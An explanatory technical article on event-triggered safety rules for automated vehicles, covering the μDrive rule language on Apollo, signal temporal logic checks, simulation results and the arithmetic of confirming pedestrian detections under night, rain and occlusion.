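# Event-triggered safety rules for automated driving and robots

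## What an event-triggered rule is and where it acts in a driving system

An event-triggered safety rule changes what an automated vehicle or robot may do from the time its software detects a particular event until a later event ends the change. For example, a rule might cap a car's speed when a pedestrian appears beside a crossing and lift the cap once the car has passed. Other rules deal with rain, flood water, roundabouts or road works. The rules are added to software that already steers, brakes and avoids collisions, and they narrow its choices where the people responsible for it want it to act more cautiously than it otherwise would.

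A car is approaching a crossing at 50 km/h in the rain, and a pedestrian standing on the kerb may step out. If the car can brake at 5 m/s² on the wet road, it needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 7 metres from 30 km/h. Software that brakes only when the pedestrian moves into the car's path may brake too late. A careful driver would slow down beforehand, and an engineer can write that habit as a rule: when the car detects a pedestrian near a crossing, if it is raining, it must stay at or below 30 km/h until it has passed the crossing.

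### From the camera to the brakes

Many driving systems split the work among modules that pass messages to one another. *μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and presents a language for writing event-triggered rules for that system. Apollo's routing module first picks the roads to the destination, and the other modules then handle the driving.

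Suppose a camera records the pedestrian on the kerb. The *perception* module turns the image and laser range measurements into an object with a type (pedestrian) and a position (40 metres ahead, on the right-hand kerb). *Prediction* software estimates where that person could be over the next few seconds, still on the kerb or partway across. The *planner* combines these estimates with the map, the route, the traffic lights and the car's own motion to choose a path and speed for the next few seconds. It produces a trajectory, a series of positions the car should occupy at successive moments. A *control* module converts the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands. Apollo's planner runs roughly every 100 milliseconds.

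An event-triggered rule takes its input from perception and acts on the planner. Wang and colleagues' software interprets perception messages as a stream of events and a description of the current scene. When a rule applies, the software overwrites planner settings, such as the maximum speed or the gap to the vehicle ahead, and leaves steering and braking to the existing modules. A speed command took effect after 109 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre and a half. A lane change took nearly a second because Apollo, the driving system, had to compute a new route first.

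A rule can also act one step later, on the finished trajectory. A *runtime monitor* is software that checks the system's state or plan against stated requirements while the system operates. At the crossing, it could reject any trajectory that passes the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a separate onboard layer that verifies trajectories from a generative model at this step. Waymo (2026) has since described that layer as AI-based. The layer is therefore an example of where a written rule could act, but it is not evidence that Waymo's own checks are written rules.

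Not every car's software is divided into modules. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, in which a neural network turns camera images into driving commands. Such a network may not produce any message equivalent to "pedestrian detected", and a rule triggered by that message would then never start. Waymo's research model EMMA also works directly from camera data, but it outputs detected objects and road layout as well as planned trajectories, so engineers can still get events from a largely learned system.

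### The parts of a rule

An *event* is a change in the perceived world that software reports at a specific moment, such as "pedestrian detected" or "rain started". A rule's *trigger* is the event that makes it start to apply. In the crossing example, the trigger is the detection of the pedestrian. A *condition* is a statement about the current scene that must be true for a triggered rule to apply, here that it is raining. The *action* is the change the rule makes to the planner, here the 30 km/h cap. The *exit event* ends the rule's effect, and it occurs when the car has passed the crossing.

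*Gating* means limiting, changing or blocking what the planner may do while a rule applies. The speed cap is one form of gating, and a ban on overtaking near the crossing would be another. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses a closely related term, "control strategy", for how a system stays safe in response to things like bad weather or other road users. Its examples include a temporary cut in maximum speed.

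All this assumes that the car should be driving there at all. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, times and other conditions for which engineers designed an automated system. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The standard treats bad weather and obscured lane lines as conditions that can change quickly during a trip, and makes the driving system responsible for determining when such a change requires it to stop normal driving. A speed rule can therefore handle moderate rain at the crossing, but a cloudburst beyond the car's design limits is a reason to end the trip.

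Ending the trip safely means reaching a *minimal risk condition*, the stable stopped state that a system should enter when it cannot continue. That state varies with the road and the problem. In *Minimal risk condition*, a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway pulls onto the hard shoulder and switches on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might stop where it is.

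### Origins in databases and applets

The core structure of event, condition and action comes from database research. *Active Database Systems*, a 1999 survey by Paton and Díaz, explains the motive with a railway that wants to add coaches to a train when too few seats remain a month before departure. Programmers could copy the check into every booking program, but it would then be hard to find and maintain. They could instead run a separate program that checks the seat count periodically, but frequent checks waste effort and rare ones lead to late reactions. An active database avoids both problems by running the check itself whenever a booking changes the data.

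The web service IFTTT ("if this then that") later let people who do not program write rules in a similar form. Its automations, called applets, do things like send an email when someone mentions the user on Twitter. Wang and colleagues took the structure of their driving rules from these applets and added the exit event.

They needed it because an applet acts once, whereas a driving situation lasts. At 50 km/h, the car takes about three seconds to cover the 40 metres to the crossing, and Apollo's planner would produce about thirty trajectories in that time. A speed cap that affected only one of them would last a tenth of a second. *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) distinguishes instantaneous, extended and sustained actions. A beep of the horn would be instantaneous and a lane change extended. The cap at the crossing is sustained, as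 are most actions that make driving more cautious.

### Events, states and standing constraints

The start of rain is an event because it happens at a moment, while raining is a state because it lasts for some time. Confusing the two produces rules that do not work. For example, if a wet-road rule has "rain started" as its trigger and the car sets off when it is already raining, that event never occurs during the trip and the rule never applies.

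People often make this mistake. In two user studies of trigger-action rules, Huang and Cakmak found that participants interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules to produce a behaviour they wanted. A decade later, in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025) still report that non-programmers often confuse events with states, which causes critical errors. Neither group studied professional engineers writing rules for cars. Those engineers may well do better, but they could make the same mistake.

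Software can derive an event from a state by comparing successive readings. Paton and Díaz give an air-traffic rule that alerts a controller when two aircraft are closer than a set distance but were farther apart than that at the previous position report. The alert goes out when the aircraft come within that distance and does not repeat with every report while they stay close.

The order of events also matters, because Wang and colleagues test a rule's conditions when its trigger occurs. If the car detects the pedestrian while the road is dry and rain begins a second later, the cap does not apply unless the software reports the pedestrian again. A second rule can cover this case, with "rain started" as the trigger and a pedestrian near the crossing as the condition.

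Together the two rules approximate a *constraint*, a requirement that always holds. Here the constraint is that the vehicle never exceeds 30 km/h near a pedestrian at a crossing in the rain. Paton and Díaz discuss a database constraint that no wire in a power network may carry a higher voltage than its type allows. Adding a wire can break this constraint, and so can changing the permitted voltage of an existing type, so each kind of update needs a rule triggered by it. Triggered rules enforce a constraint only if their author has thought of every event that could break it, whereas a runtime monitor can test the constraint on every planned trajectory, whatever happened beforehand.

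### How the rule at the crossing can fail

| Failure | What happens at the crossing |
|---|---|
| Missed event | Perception overlooks the pedestrian, and the car continues at 50 km/h. |
| False event | Perception takes a figure on a poster for a pedestrian, and the car slows for nobody. |
| Late event | Perception reports the pedestrian when too little road remains to slow down gently. |
| Wrong response | The rule starts on time but sets the cap at 45 km/h, from which the car still needs about 16 metres to stop. |
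| Conflict with another rule | A wet-road rule forbids hard braking while the pedestrian rule demands a stop within 20 metres. |
| No rule | A person on a scooter approaches, and every rule mentions only pedestrians. |

A *missed firing* occurs when the situation is real but the rule does not start. This can happen because the system overlooks the pedestrian, or because it overlooks the rain and the condition therefore stays false. A *false firing* occurs when the rule starts although the situation is not real. It can look like caution but still leave a car standing in traffic. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over and waits until a remote assistant looks through the cameras and recognises an empty bag.

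Reacting a second late can be as dangerous as not seeing the pedestrian at all. If the car brakes gently, slowing by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 31 metres to slow from 50 to 30 km/h. If it starts braking 40 metres before the crossing, it reaches 30 km/h with 9 metres left, just enough for the 7-metre emergency stop. If it starts a second later, it travels 14 metres before braking and reaches the crossing still above 30 km/h.

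If braking is limited to the same gentle rate, the car needs 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so no trajectory can satisfy both the wet-road rule and the requirement to stop within 20 metres.

### Why people want such rules, and the main doubt

A safety officer or regulator can read the crossing rule without knowing how the planner works. An engineer who decides that 30 km/h is too fast can change one number without retraining a neural network, although the changed rule still needs testing. If the car logs each trigger, condition and exit event, an investigator can later establish whether the rule started and what it did. Such records could become more useful as regulators ask for more evidence. UN News (2026) reported that new UN regulations on automated driving require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems and monitor their vehicles' performance on the road.

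Rules also appeal to people who distrust a single learned system. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on end-to-end models introduces risks because even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, and Tesla drew nearly the opposite lesson from its own experience. According to Understanding AI, Tesla moved away from hand-written code because human values are difficult to codify. A speed cap at a crossing is much easier to write down than how assertively to edge into a busy junction, where a learned planner may have the advantage.

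The main doubt about these rules, even the easy ones, is whether perception will trigger them correctly. Wang and colleagues treat the correctness of perception as outside the scope of their work. Apollo had no weather detection, so they added an interface for their software to receive weather information from elsewhere. A rule can also fail when every component works as built, for example if perception misses a pedestrian. The European Commission counts missed and false detections among the hazards that can arise without a system fault.

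A second check on perception would help but is hard to build. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain that traditional safety monitors work well when engineers can measure the relevant states and write down the hazards. Such a monitor can check the main system's output against a redundant source of observation. For complex visual tasks, they argue, there is no straightforward alternative to deep neural networks, so a monitor that must detect whether someone is standing on the kerb may have to rely on another network of the same kind.

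## Writing a rule: trigger, condition, action and exit

Even with perfect perception, a rule can fail because of how its author wrote it. μDrive, a language that Wang and colleagues built on Apollo, is a useful example because they published its grammar and a step-by-step definition of how its rules run. They designed it to let passengers tell a car how they like to travel. A cautious passenger can slow the car in fog and an impatient one can favour lane changes, so the language doesn't guarantee that a rule makes driving safer.

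### The five parts of a μDrive rule

Each μDrive rule has a name, a trigger, any number of conditions (including none), one or more actions and at most one exit event. The crossing rule looks like this:

```
rule "Slow for pedestrians at crossings in the rain"
trigger
  pedestrian_near_crossing
condition
  is_raining
then
  max_speed(30)
until
  crossing_passed
end
```

The action `max_speed` comes from μDrive. The other names here only follow its style, and an engineer would have to connect each one to something the car's software reports.

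Triggers fall into four classes: traffic signals, road scenarios, weather and obstacles. Traffic signals include crosswalks, stop signs and speed limits as well as traffic lights. Road scenarios include intersections, lane changes and arrival at the destination. A special event called `always` occurs at every step and suits preferences that should last the whole trip, such as keeping to one side of the lane.

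Most actions set a speed or a distance, or order a manoeuvre:

| Group | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | `max_speed(30)` | Keeps the car at or below 30 km/h |
| Speed | `cruise_speed(30)` | Makes 30 km/h the planner's default speed |
| Speed | `decrease_to(2,30)` | Slows the car to 30 km/h at 2 m/s² |
| Distance | `follow_dist(20)` | Sets the gap to a moving obstacle ahead |
| Distance | `prep_dist(100)` | Starts preparing for an intersection 100 metres before it |
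| Manoeuvre | `change_lane(left,1)` | Moves the car one lane to the left |
| Manoeuvre | `pull_over` | Takes the car to the side of the road |

Similar actions can have quite different effects. `cruise_speed(30)` changes a default, which is weaker than a cap, so it would be the wrong choice at the crossing. `max_speed(30)` sets a cap but no braking rate, so an author who wants gentle braking needs `decrease_to`. `speed_range` limits the speeds that the planner may propose, but it has no effect unless the rules also switch on trajectory checking with `check_traj`.

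A few actions relax restrictions on the car. For example, a rule can use `comply_signs` to let the car disregard traffic signs. Wang and colleagues admit this may be dangerous in general but think it could help in an emergency. Anyone reviewing a set of safety rules in this language should look for such actions first.

### How the rules run

While the car drives, μDrive keeps track of the *scene* (what perception currently reports about the world), the *events* now occurring, the *active rules* and the *planner settings*. At each step it does the following:

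1. It builds the scene and the set of events from perception's latest messages.
2. It looks for rules whose trigger is among the events and whose conditions are true in the scene, and makes them active.
3. It deactivates any active rule whose exit event is among the events.
4. It writes the actions of every active rule into the planner settings, for example by replacing the maximum speed with 30 km/h.
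5. It carries out any *online actions*, which are commands that a person gives during the trip.

The planner then computes a trajectory with these settings, the car moves, and the next step begins with a new scene.

When the perception system detects the pedestrian at the crossing and the scene includes rain, μDrive activates the rule. The cap stays in force until the software detects that the car has passed the crossing. If the car turns into a side street 10 metres before the crossing, it never passes it, so the exit event never occurs and the cap remains for the rest of the trip. A better exit event would be "crossing no longer ahead", which covers both cases.

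The definition itself has a smaller gap. Step 3 removes the rule from the active set, but no step restores the old maximum speed. Wang and colleagues write elsewhere that settings last until the rules no longer apply, so they presumably intend the old value to return. An engineer building a similar system should make this reset explicit, for instance by starting every step from the default settings.

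Whether a rule starts also depends on how the software reports events. Suppose the rule's author adds a condition that the crossing must be within 40 metres, and perception reports the pedestrian at 60 metres. If the software reports the event only once, the condition is false and the rule never starts. If it keeps reporting the event while the pedestrian stands there, μDrive tests the condition at every step and activates the rule at 40 metres. *FIXDRIVE* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes μDrive's events as states that the software monitors, which fits repeated reporting, but event names such as `entering_junction` suggest something brief. The rule's author has to find out how each event behaves before relying on it.

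### A dry-weather permission that survives the rain

Wang and colleagues use an example from Madeira, where drivers may go 10 km/h faster on some motorways in dry weather. Suppose that the ordinary limit is 90 km/h. One way to write the allowance is:

```
rule "Dry-weather allowance"
trigger
  entering_motorway
condition
  !is_raining
then
  max_speed(100)
until
  exiting_motorway
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose a car joins the motorway on a dry road, so μDrive activates the rule, and ten minutes later it starts to rain. Under the written definition, the rule stays active, because the condition is checked only in step 2, when a rule becomes active, and step 3 checks only for the exit event. The car may therefore drive at 100 km/h in the rain until it leaves the motorway. If it can brake at 5 m/s² on the wet road, it needs 77 metres to stop from that speed, about 15 metres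 more than from 90 km/h.

The opposite order is harmless, because a car that joins in the rain does not get the allowance when the weather clears and just arrives a little later. The crossing rule is dangerous when rain starts after the trigger. So if a rule restricts the car, its author should worry most about conditions that become true after the trigger, and if it permits something, about conditions that stop being true.

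This problem is hard to fix in μDrive. A second rule that sets the limit to 90 km/h when rain starts would not activate, because μDrive does not activate a rule that would change a setting an active rule already controls. Changing the exit event to "rain started" ends the allowance in the rain, but then a car that leaves the motorway in dry weather keeps the allowance on a slower road. The author cannot list both events because the grammar allows only one exit event. There is also a `clear_rule` action, but μDrive's formal definition treats every action as a change to a planner setting, so it is unclear what clearing a rule would do and whether the rule could start again.

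A cleaner repair is to define the situation first and derive the events from it. The software treats "dry motorway" as true when the car is on a motorway and the weather source positively reports dry conditions. It then reports one event when this becomes true and another when it becomes false:

```
rule "Dry-weather allowance"
trigger
  dry_motorway_started
then
  max_speed(100)
until
  dry_motorway_ended
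end
```

| What happens | Limit under the first rule | Limit under the corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| The car joins in dry weather | 100 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Rain starts | 100 km/h | 90 km/h |
| The weather is dry again | 100 km/h | 100 km/h |
| The car leaves the motorway | The allowance ends | The allowance ends |

The corrected rule also uses the words "positively reports" so that losing the weather feed ends the allowance. In the first rule, `!is_raining` could be true simply because the feed had failed.

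The timing of a rule is easy to misread, as an example that Sun and colleagues obtained from a language model shows. Its trigger is `always`, and its condition is a vehicle less than 10 metres ahead. Its actions set several distances, including the following distance, and it has no exit. They describe it as adjusting the car's behaviour when a vehicle is that close. Under μDrive's written definition, however, the rule would become active the first time this happened and stay active for the rest of the trip. Either their software tests conditions more often than the definition requires, or the settings persist and nobody objects, which is plausible for larger gaps. The same persistence would be a concern in a rule that permitted the car to drive faster.

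### The same requirement as a formula

The crossing rule changes a planner setting but sets no deadline for slowing down. A car that takes ten seconds to slow down has the right setting throughout and still passes the pedestrian too fast. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which can express such a deadline. An STL formula is a requirement on quantities that change over time, and software can check it against a record of them. In a later paper, Maler and Ničković give an example in which, whenever a trigger rises, a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay below 1 for at least 300.

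Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, used STL to turn Chinese traffic law into formulas for testing driving software. Their notation has three operators that matter here. `G` means that something always holds, `F[0,3]` means that it holds at some moment in the next three time units, and `U` means that one thing holds until another becomes true. With time in seconds, the crossing requirement becomes:

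```
G( (pedestrian & raining & ahead)
   -> F[0,3]( ahead & ((speed <= 30) U passed) ) )
```

Here `ahead` means that the crossing lies within the next 40 metres, and the arrow means "if … then". The rule says that whenever it is raining and a pedestrian is at a crossing ahead, the car must be down to 30 km/h within three seconds and before it reaches the crossing, and must stay at that speed until it has passed. The deadline allows gentle braking, since slowing from 50 to 30 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds and a μDrive speed command takes another 0.1 seconds.

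The second `ahead` is necessary. A car that stays at 50 km/h covers 40 metres in 2.9 seconds, so without that word it would satisfy the formula by passing the crossing within the deadline, even though it never slowed down.

The law rarely sets deadlines. Article 38 of the Chinese regulations allows a car that has crossed the stop line when the light turns yellow to continue, but sets no time limit for it to move. Sun and colleagues chose two time steps and let users change the number. For a car approaching a yellow light with room to stop, they required a speed below 0.5 km/h within three time steps. They could express 57 of the 60 rules they examined, but not, for example, the duty to obey the instructions of ferry staff. They could test only 24, often because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway tracks.

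Both notations also depend on definitions that do not appear in the rules themselves. LawBreaker's variable for a pedestrian with priority ahead counts people on a crosswalk only if they are within five metres of the car. Even from 30 km/h, a car braking at 5 m/s² needs seven metres to stop. A rule that uses this variable therefore takes effect too late, although a reader may take it as a duty to slow down for pedestrians in good time.

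### Robustness values

A formula can yield more than a pass or a fail. A *robustness value* is a number for how far a trajectory is from breaking the formula, an idea that Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, treat in general form. In the version that Sun and colleagues use, the value of "speed < 60" at any moment is 60 minus the speed. For two requirements joined by "and", the software takes the smaller value, and for "or" the larger. "Not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over the period, and "eventually" the largest. For a speed limit of 60 km/h that must always hold, the robustness value is therefore

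ρ = min over all times *t* of (60 − speed(*t*)).

A car that never exceeds 50 km/h scores 10, and one that reaches 90 km/h scores −30. A score of zero or less counts as a violation. In another example, the car gains 1 km/h at each time step, so the violation begins at step 60. With a warning threshold of 5, the software detects the near miss at step 55.

At the crossing, a car driving at exactly 30 km/h obeys `max_speed(30)`, but its robustness value for "speed ≤ 30" is 0, which this scoring counts as a violation. Setting the cap slightly below the formula's limit avoids this.

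Values from different formulas are not comparable either. The yellow-light requirement is a speed below 0.5 km/h at some point, so its value is at most 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, reached when the car stops completely, whereas a speed rule can easily yield 10. Combining requirements can also mix units, because the software may compare a margin in km/h with one in metres and keep the smaller number.

An engineer would normally want both notations. The μDrive rule is easier to read and contains something the planner can carry out directly. The formula specifies the result the car must achieve and the deadline, whichever planner it uses. Like any standing constraint, it also applies when rain starts late. Formulas can also be used during driving. *REDriver* (2024) checks planned trajectories against STL formulas and repairs those that are about to violate one. But it is most practical to write the rule in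 one notation and test it with the other.

### What happened when μDrive was put to the test

Wang and colleagues adapted LawBreaker's formulas to Apollo 9.0 and searched in simulation for situations in which Apollo broke traffic law, crashed or got stuck. They then replayed these situations with μDrive switched on. One of their rules, based on the California driver's handbook, slowed the car to 15 km/h from 100 metres before an intersection.

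The μDrive paper reports ten scenarios, with 20 runs of each experiment. On its own, Apollo passed at most 40% of the runs in any scenario, and none in seven of them. With μDrive, it passed every run. In one scenario, Apollo drove above 30 km/h in fog, rain or snow, with a robustness value of −0.2 for one part of the law. μDrive raised this to 1.2. In another, Apollo stopped behind an obstacle in the fast lane instead of changing lanes and never reached its destination. μDrive raised the robustness value there from −20 to 8.8.

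Where Apollo had entered an intersection on a yellow light, the new rules improved its compliance with the yellow- and red-light requirements, but the value for the green-light requirement dropped from 10.7 to 2.0. The car still complied with the law, but by a smaller margin. Wang and colleagues attribute such drops to the car's slow approach.

The formulas alone can miss violations. In two scenarios, Apollo turned across oncoming or straight-moving traffic and crashed, yet its robustness values were positive. The formulas could not check complicated right-of-way questions, and the researchers found the violations by inspecting the runs.

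The researchers chose scenarios in which Apollo had already failed and wrote commands with those failures in mind. The perfect pass rate therefore shows that someone who knows what went wrong can prevent it, but not how well the rules would work in traffic that nobody had studied. Even in the same scenario, 20 successes in 20 runs are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

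Some of the commands were not event-triggered rules. Apollo could not recognise a congested intersection or work out when to yield while turning, so Wang and colleagues handled these situations with online actions, in which a person tells the car to stop and later to start again. At least three of the ten scenarios use online actions. The results in those scenarios show that Apollo's planner follows a timely command, but not that software would have issued it.

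The researchers assumed that perception was correct and supplied the weather through their own interface. LawBreaker had likewise given Apollo the true positions of obstacles, because Apollo's perception was still under development. Perception errors, such as missing a pedestrian or failing to detect rain, were therefore unlikely to affect the results.

Six of the sixteen legal requirements listed, mostly about indicators, warning lights and other signals, could not be tested. For instance, μDrive could issue a command to switch on the fog lights, but the command had no effect in Apollo's vehicle model.

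Distance commands took effect about as fast as speed commands, in roughly a tenth of a second, and the slowest lane change took 1.1 seconds. These times run from the command to its effect in the planner. They exclude the time perception takes to detect the event and the time the car takes to slow down. Adding rules causes little delay. Reading a program of 20 rules took 25 milliseconds, and the reading runs in parallel with the driving software without blocking it.

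### Later rule languages

μDrive itself does not seem to have appeared in a journal or conference. Poskitt (2026), one of its authors, does not include it in a list of refereed publications from February 2026, although the list does include FIXDRIVE, which restates the grammar and uses the language for repairs. It also includes *AgentSpec* (2025), which carries the same form over to AI agents and robots and likewise tests conditions when the trigger occurs.

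Newer languages for driving often share μDrive's form but serve another purpose. The triggers in *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) have conditions, actions and parameters, but they select data for a vehicle to collect. The grammar has no exit event, which is reasonable for an action that does not have to last. OpenSCENARIO DSL, which *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) uses, describes how the vehicles in a test should behave. It can produce a rainy crossing but does not tell the car's planner what to do there. *ScenicRules* (2026) comes closer to judging the driving itself, with STL formulas for a car's objectives and an order of priority among them.

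Other researchers start from the text of the law. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates the junction rules of the British Highway Code into Logical English, a restricted form of English that computers can process. It found explicit duties and prohibitions in only some of the rules. Most of the others describe how a good driver behaves, in terms that people understand but software can't interpret. *SafeAuto* (2025) uses a language model to turn traffic rules into logical statements and instructs it to ignore anything that a driver "may" do. This prevents a permission from lasting too long, but it would also remove Madeira's dry-weather allowance.

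Rules that depend on the country and the weather also need maintenance. *DriveMCP* (2026), a driver-assistance framework, stores excerpts from traffic law in versioned packages for each country, including a German one with speed limits that apply "when wet". Each answer includes the version of the package it came from, so an investigator can find out which text the system used on the day of an incident, even if someone has since corrected it.

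## Detecting pedestrians reliably enough to fire a rule

The μDrive experiments assumed correct perception. On a real street, a detector's output is intermittent. It may detect a person standing still on the kerb in three camera frames, miss them in the fourth and detect them again in the fifth. Software has to turn this output into a single event, early enough to be useful and with few false alarms.

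### From frames to one event

For every image or laser scan, a detector outputs boxes around the objects it has found, each with a type and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An engineer could get from these boxes to "pedestrian near crossing" with the following steps, in which the numbers are only examples:

1. Discard boxes whose score is below a *confidence threshold* of 0.5.
2. Link boxes in successive frames that probably show the same person. This is *tracking*, and it also gives the person's speed and direction.
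3. Accept the person as real after 3 hits in the last 5 frames.
4. Check that this person is less than 40 metres ahead, and is either standing at the crossing or moving towards the car's path.
5. Report the event, which starts the rule.
6. Keep the rule on, with easier tests than those that started it, until the exit event.

At the same threshold, different detectors can miss very different shares of pedestrians. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons, a set of street images from 31 European cities. At a threshold of 0.5, the best detector missed 8.1% of the pedestrians and another, ALFNet, missed 43.9%. With no threshold, these two missed 1.2% and 7.2%, but a detector without a threshold also reports its random guesses. A team that replaces its detector and keeps the old threshold may therefore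 change when every pedestrian rule fires.

The order of steps 3 and 4 also matters. If the software starts counting hits only when the person is within 40 metres, the car uses up some of its braking distance before the count finishes. If the count starts at the first sighting, say at 60 metres, it has normally finished by the time the car is 40 metres from the person.

### The arithmetic of confirmation

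Suppose the detector runs at 10 frames a second, misses a real pedestrian in 10% of frames and reports a non-existent one in 1%. If the errors in different frames are independent, the chance of at least 3 hits in 5 frames is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991.

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five hits. For a non-existent pedestrian, the same sum with a hit rate of 0.01 gives 0.00001, or one false confirmation in about 100,000 windows. Other windows strike a different balance:

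| Hits required | Fires for a real pedestrian | False confirmations | Length of window | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | 90% | 1 in 100 | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| 2 in 3 | 97.2% | 1 in 3,400 | 0.3 s | 4.2 m |
| 3 in 3 | 72.9% | 1 in 1 million | 0.3 s | 4.2 m |
| 3 in 5 | 99.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 s | 6.9 m |
| 5 in 5 | 59.0% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.5 s | 6.9 m |

A false alarm in one of every 100,000 windows is more frequent than it sounds, because a new window ends with every frame, which makes 36,000 windows an hour. Even if false alarms in overlapping windows count as one firing, the rule would fire with no pedestrian present about once every five hours of driving. That is tolerable for a speed cap, since covering 40 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 takes about two seconds longer. It would be much less tolerable for hard braking with another car close behind.

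The delay in confirming a pedestrian matters more. A car that starts braking gently 40 metres away slows to 30 km/h with 9 metres left, and it needs 7 of those for an emergency stop. If it first travels 6.9 metres while confirming the pedestrian, only about 2 metres remain, too few for that stop. The 6.9 metres assumes that confirmation takes the full half-second window. In 73% of cases, the detector finds the pedestrian in all of the first three frames, and the rule can start after 0.3 seconds.

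### Keeping the rule on

A score that hovers around the threshold can still make the rule flicker. If hits and misses alternate, one window of five frames contains three hits and the next contains two, so the rule starts and stops five times a second. Hysteresis prevents this. For example, the software could require a score of 0.5 and three hits to start the rule, but only a score of 0.3 and one hit in the last second to keep it active. The distance test needs a similar margin because distance estimates also fluctuate.

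The exit condition has to tolerate short gaps in detection. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of a miss, a rule that ends after three misses in a row would end while the pedestrian is still there in about 2.4% of 40-metre approaches at 50 km/h. Requiring ten misses in a row makes this practically impossible under the same assumption. But objects can also block the view of a pedestrian for many frames in a row. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s takes 3.6 seconds to pass behind a five-metre van, which is 36 frames.

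A longer timeout would cover the van but not a lorry or a person who stops behind it. It is safer to end the cap only when the crossing is no longer ahead, or when the sensors have a clear view of the kerb and the road and detect nobody there.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports a simulation of attacks on laser sensing. When the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The controller had treated the reappearing vehicle as a new one. A pedestrian rule that restarts its count after every gap in detection would lose time in the same way.

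### Why real misses are worse than the arithmetic

Most things that hide people, such as darkness, a wet lens or a parked car, affect many frames in a row, so a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely. The calculation doesn't account for this.

Suppose that 95% of pedestrians are easy to see, and the detector misses them in 5.8% of frames. The other 5% wear dark clothes on an unlit road, and the detector misses them in 90% of frames. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the first window of five frames now fails for 5.1% of pedestrians instead of 0.9%, and nearly all of those are people in dark clothes. At 50 km/h the car gets about 29 frames in the last 40 metres, but even then the rule would start for only about one in ten of the people in dark clothes. It would therefore never start in about 4.5% of all encounters, compared with practically none if misses were independent.

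False detections also cluster. If the detector mistakes a figure on a poster for a person in every frame, the false detection passes a confirmation window of any length.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a safety argument for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and another 5 lead to a crash. If each detection had an independent 10% chance of missing, 14 misses in a row would happen once in 100 trillion attempts. The case matters only because real misses come in runs, which makes 14 in a row more likely.

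Rain on the camera can cause such a run. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) counted a detection as successful only if the pedestrian was detected in three consecutive frames. The average detection rate over ten-second intervals was 100% with a dry lens and 8.3% in rain. Blowing air across the lens raised the rate in rain to 41.6%. The two rates in rain are close to one-twelfth and five-twelfths, so the sample was probably tiny, but a detector that works in dry weather can clearly fail for seconds at a time.

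### Measurements at night, in rain and behind obstacles

Recent tests have measured the effect of these conditions, though with different metrics. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compares detection on day and night images from EuroCity Persons. It reports a *log-average miss rate*, which averages the share of pedestrians missed over settings that allow between one false detection per hundred images and one per image.

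In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset and tested them on bad-weather and night images from the ACDC dataset. A detector's *recall* is the share of real pedestrians it finds. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) counts misses on KITTI, an older set of driving images.

| Test | Measure | Easier case | Harder case |
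|---|---|---|---|
| George and colleagues, Pedestron detector, all pedestrians | Log-average miss rate | 14% by day | 20% at night |
| The same, partly hidden pedestrians | Log-average miss rate | 24% by day | 31% at night |
| George and colleagues, YOLO26x detector, partly hidden pedestrians | Log-average miss rate | 22% by day | 36% at night |
| Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m detector | Recall | 55% on clear days | 42% in rain, 36% at night |
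| *Occlusion for Free* | Share missed | 3% of fully visible people | 27% of largely hidden people |

Requiring 3 hits in 5 frames lowers the chance of detection when the hit rate is below 50%. At a recall of 36%, this confirmation window would fire only a quarter of the time, even if misses were independent. But these recall figures are averages over all labelled pedestrians, including those still too far away for any rule to apply. The detectors' training data also included no rain or darkness, and some of the drop in recall may come from the change of dataset.

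When George and colleagues trained Pedestron further on 4,000 real night images, its overall miss rate at night fell from 20% to 14%, the same as by day. YOLO26x improved from 36% to 28% on partly hidden pedestrians but remained worse than its daytime 22%.

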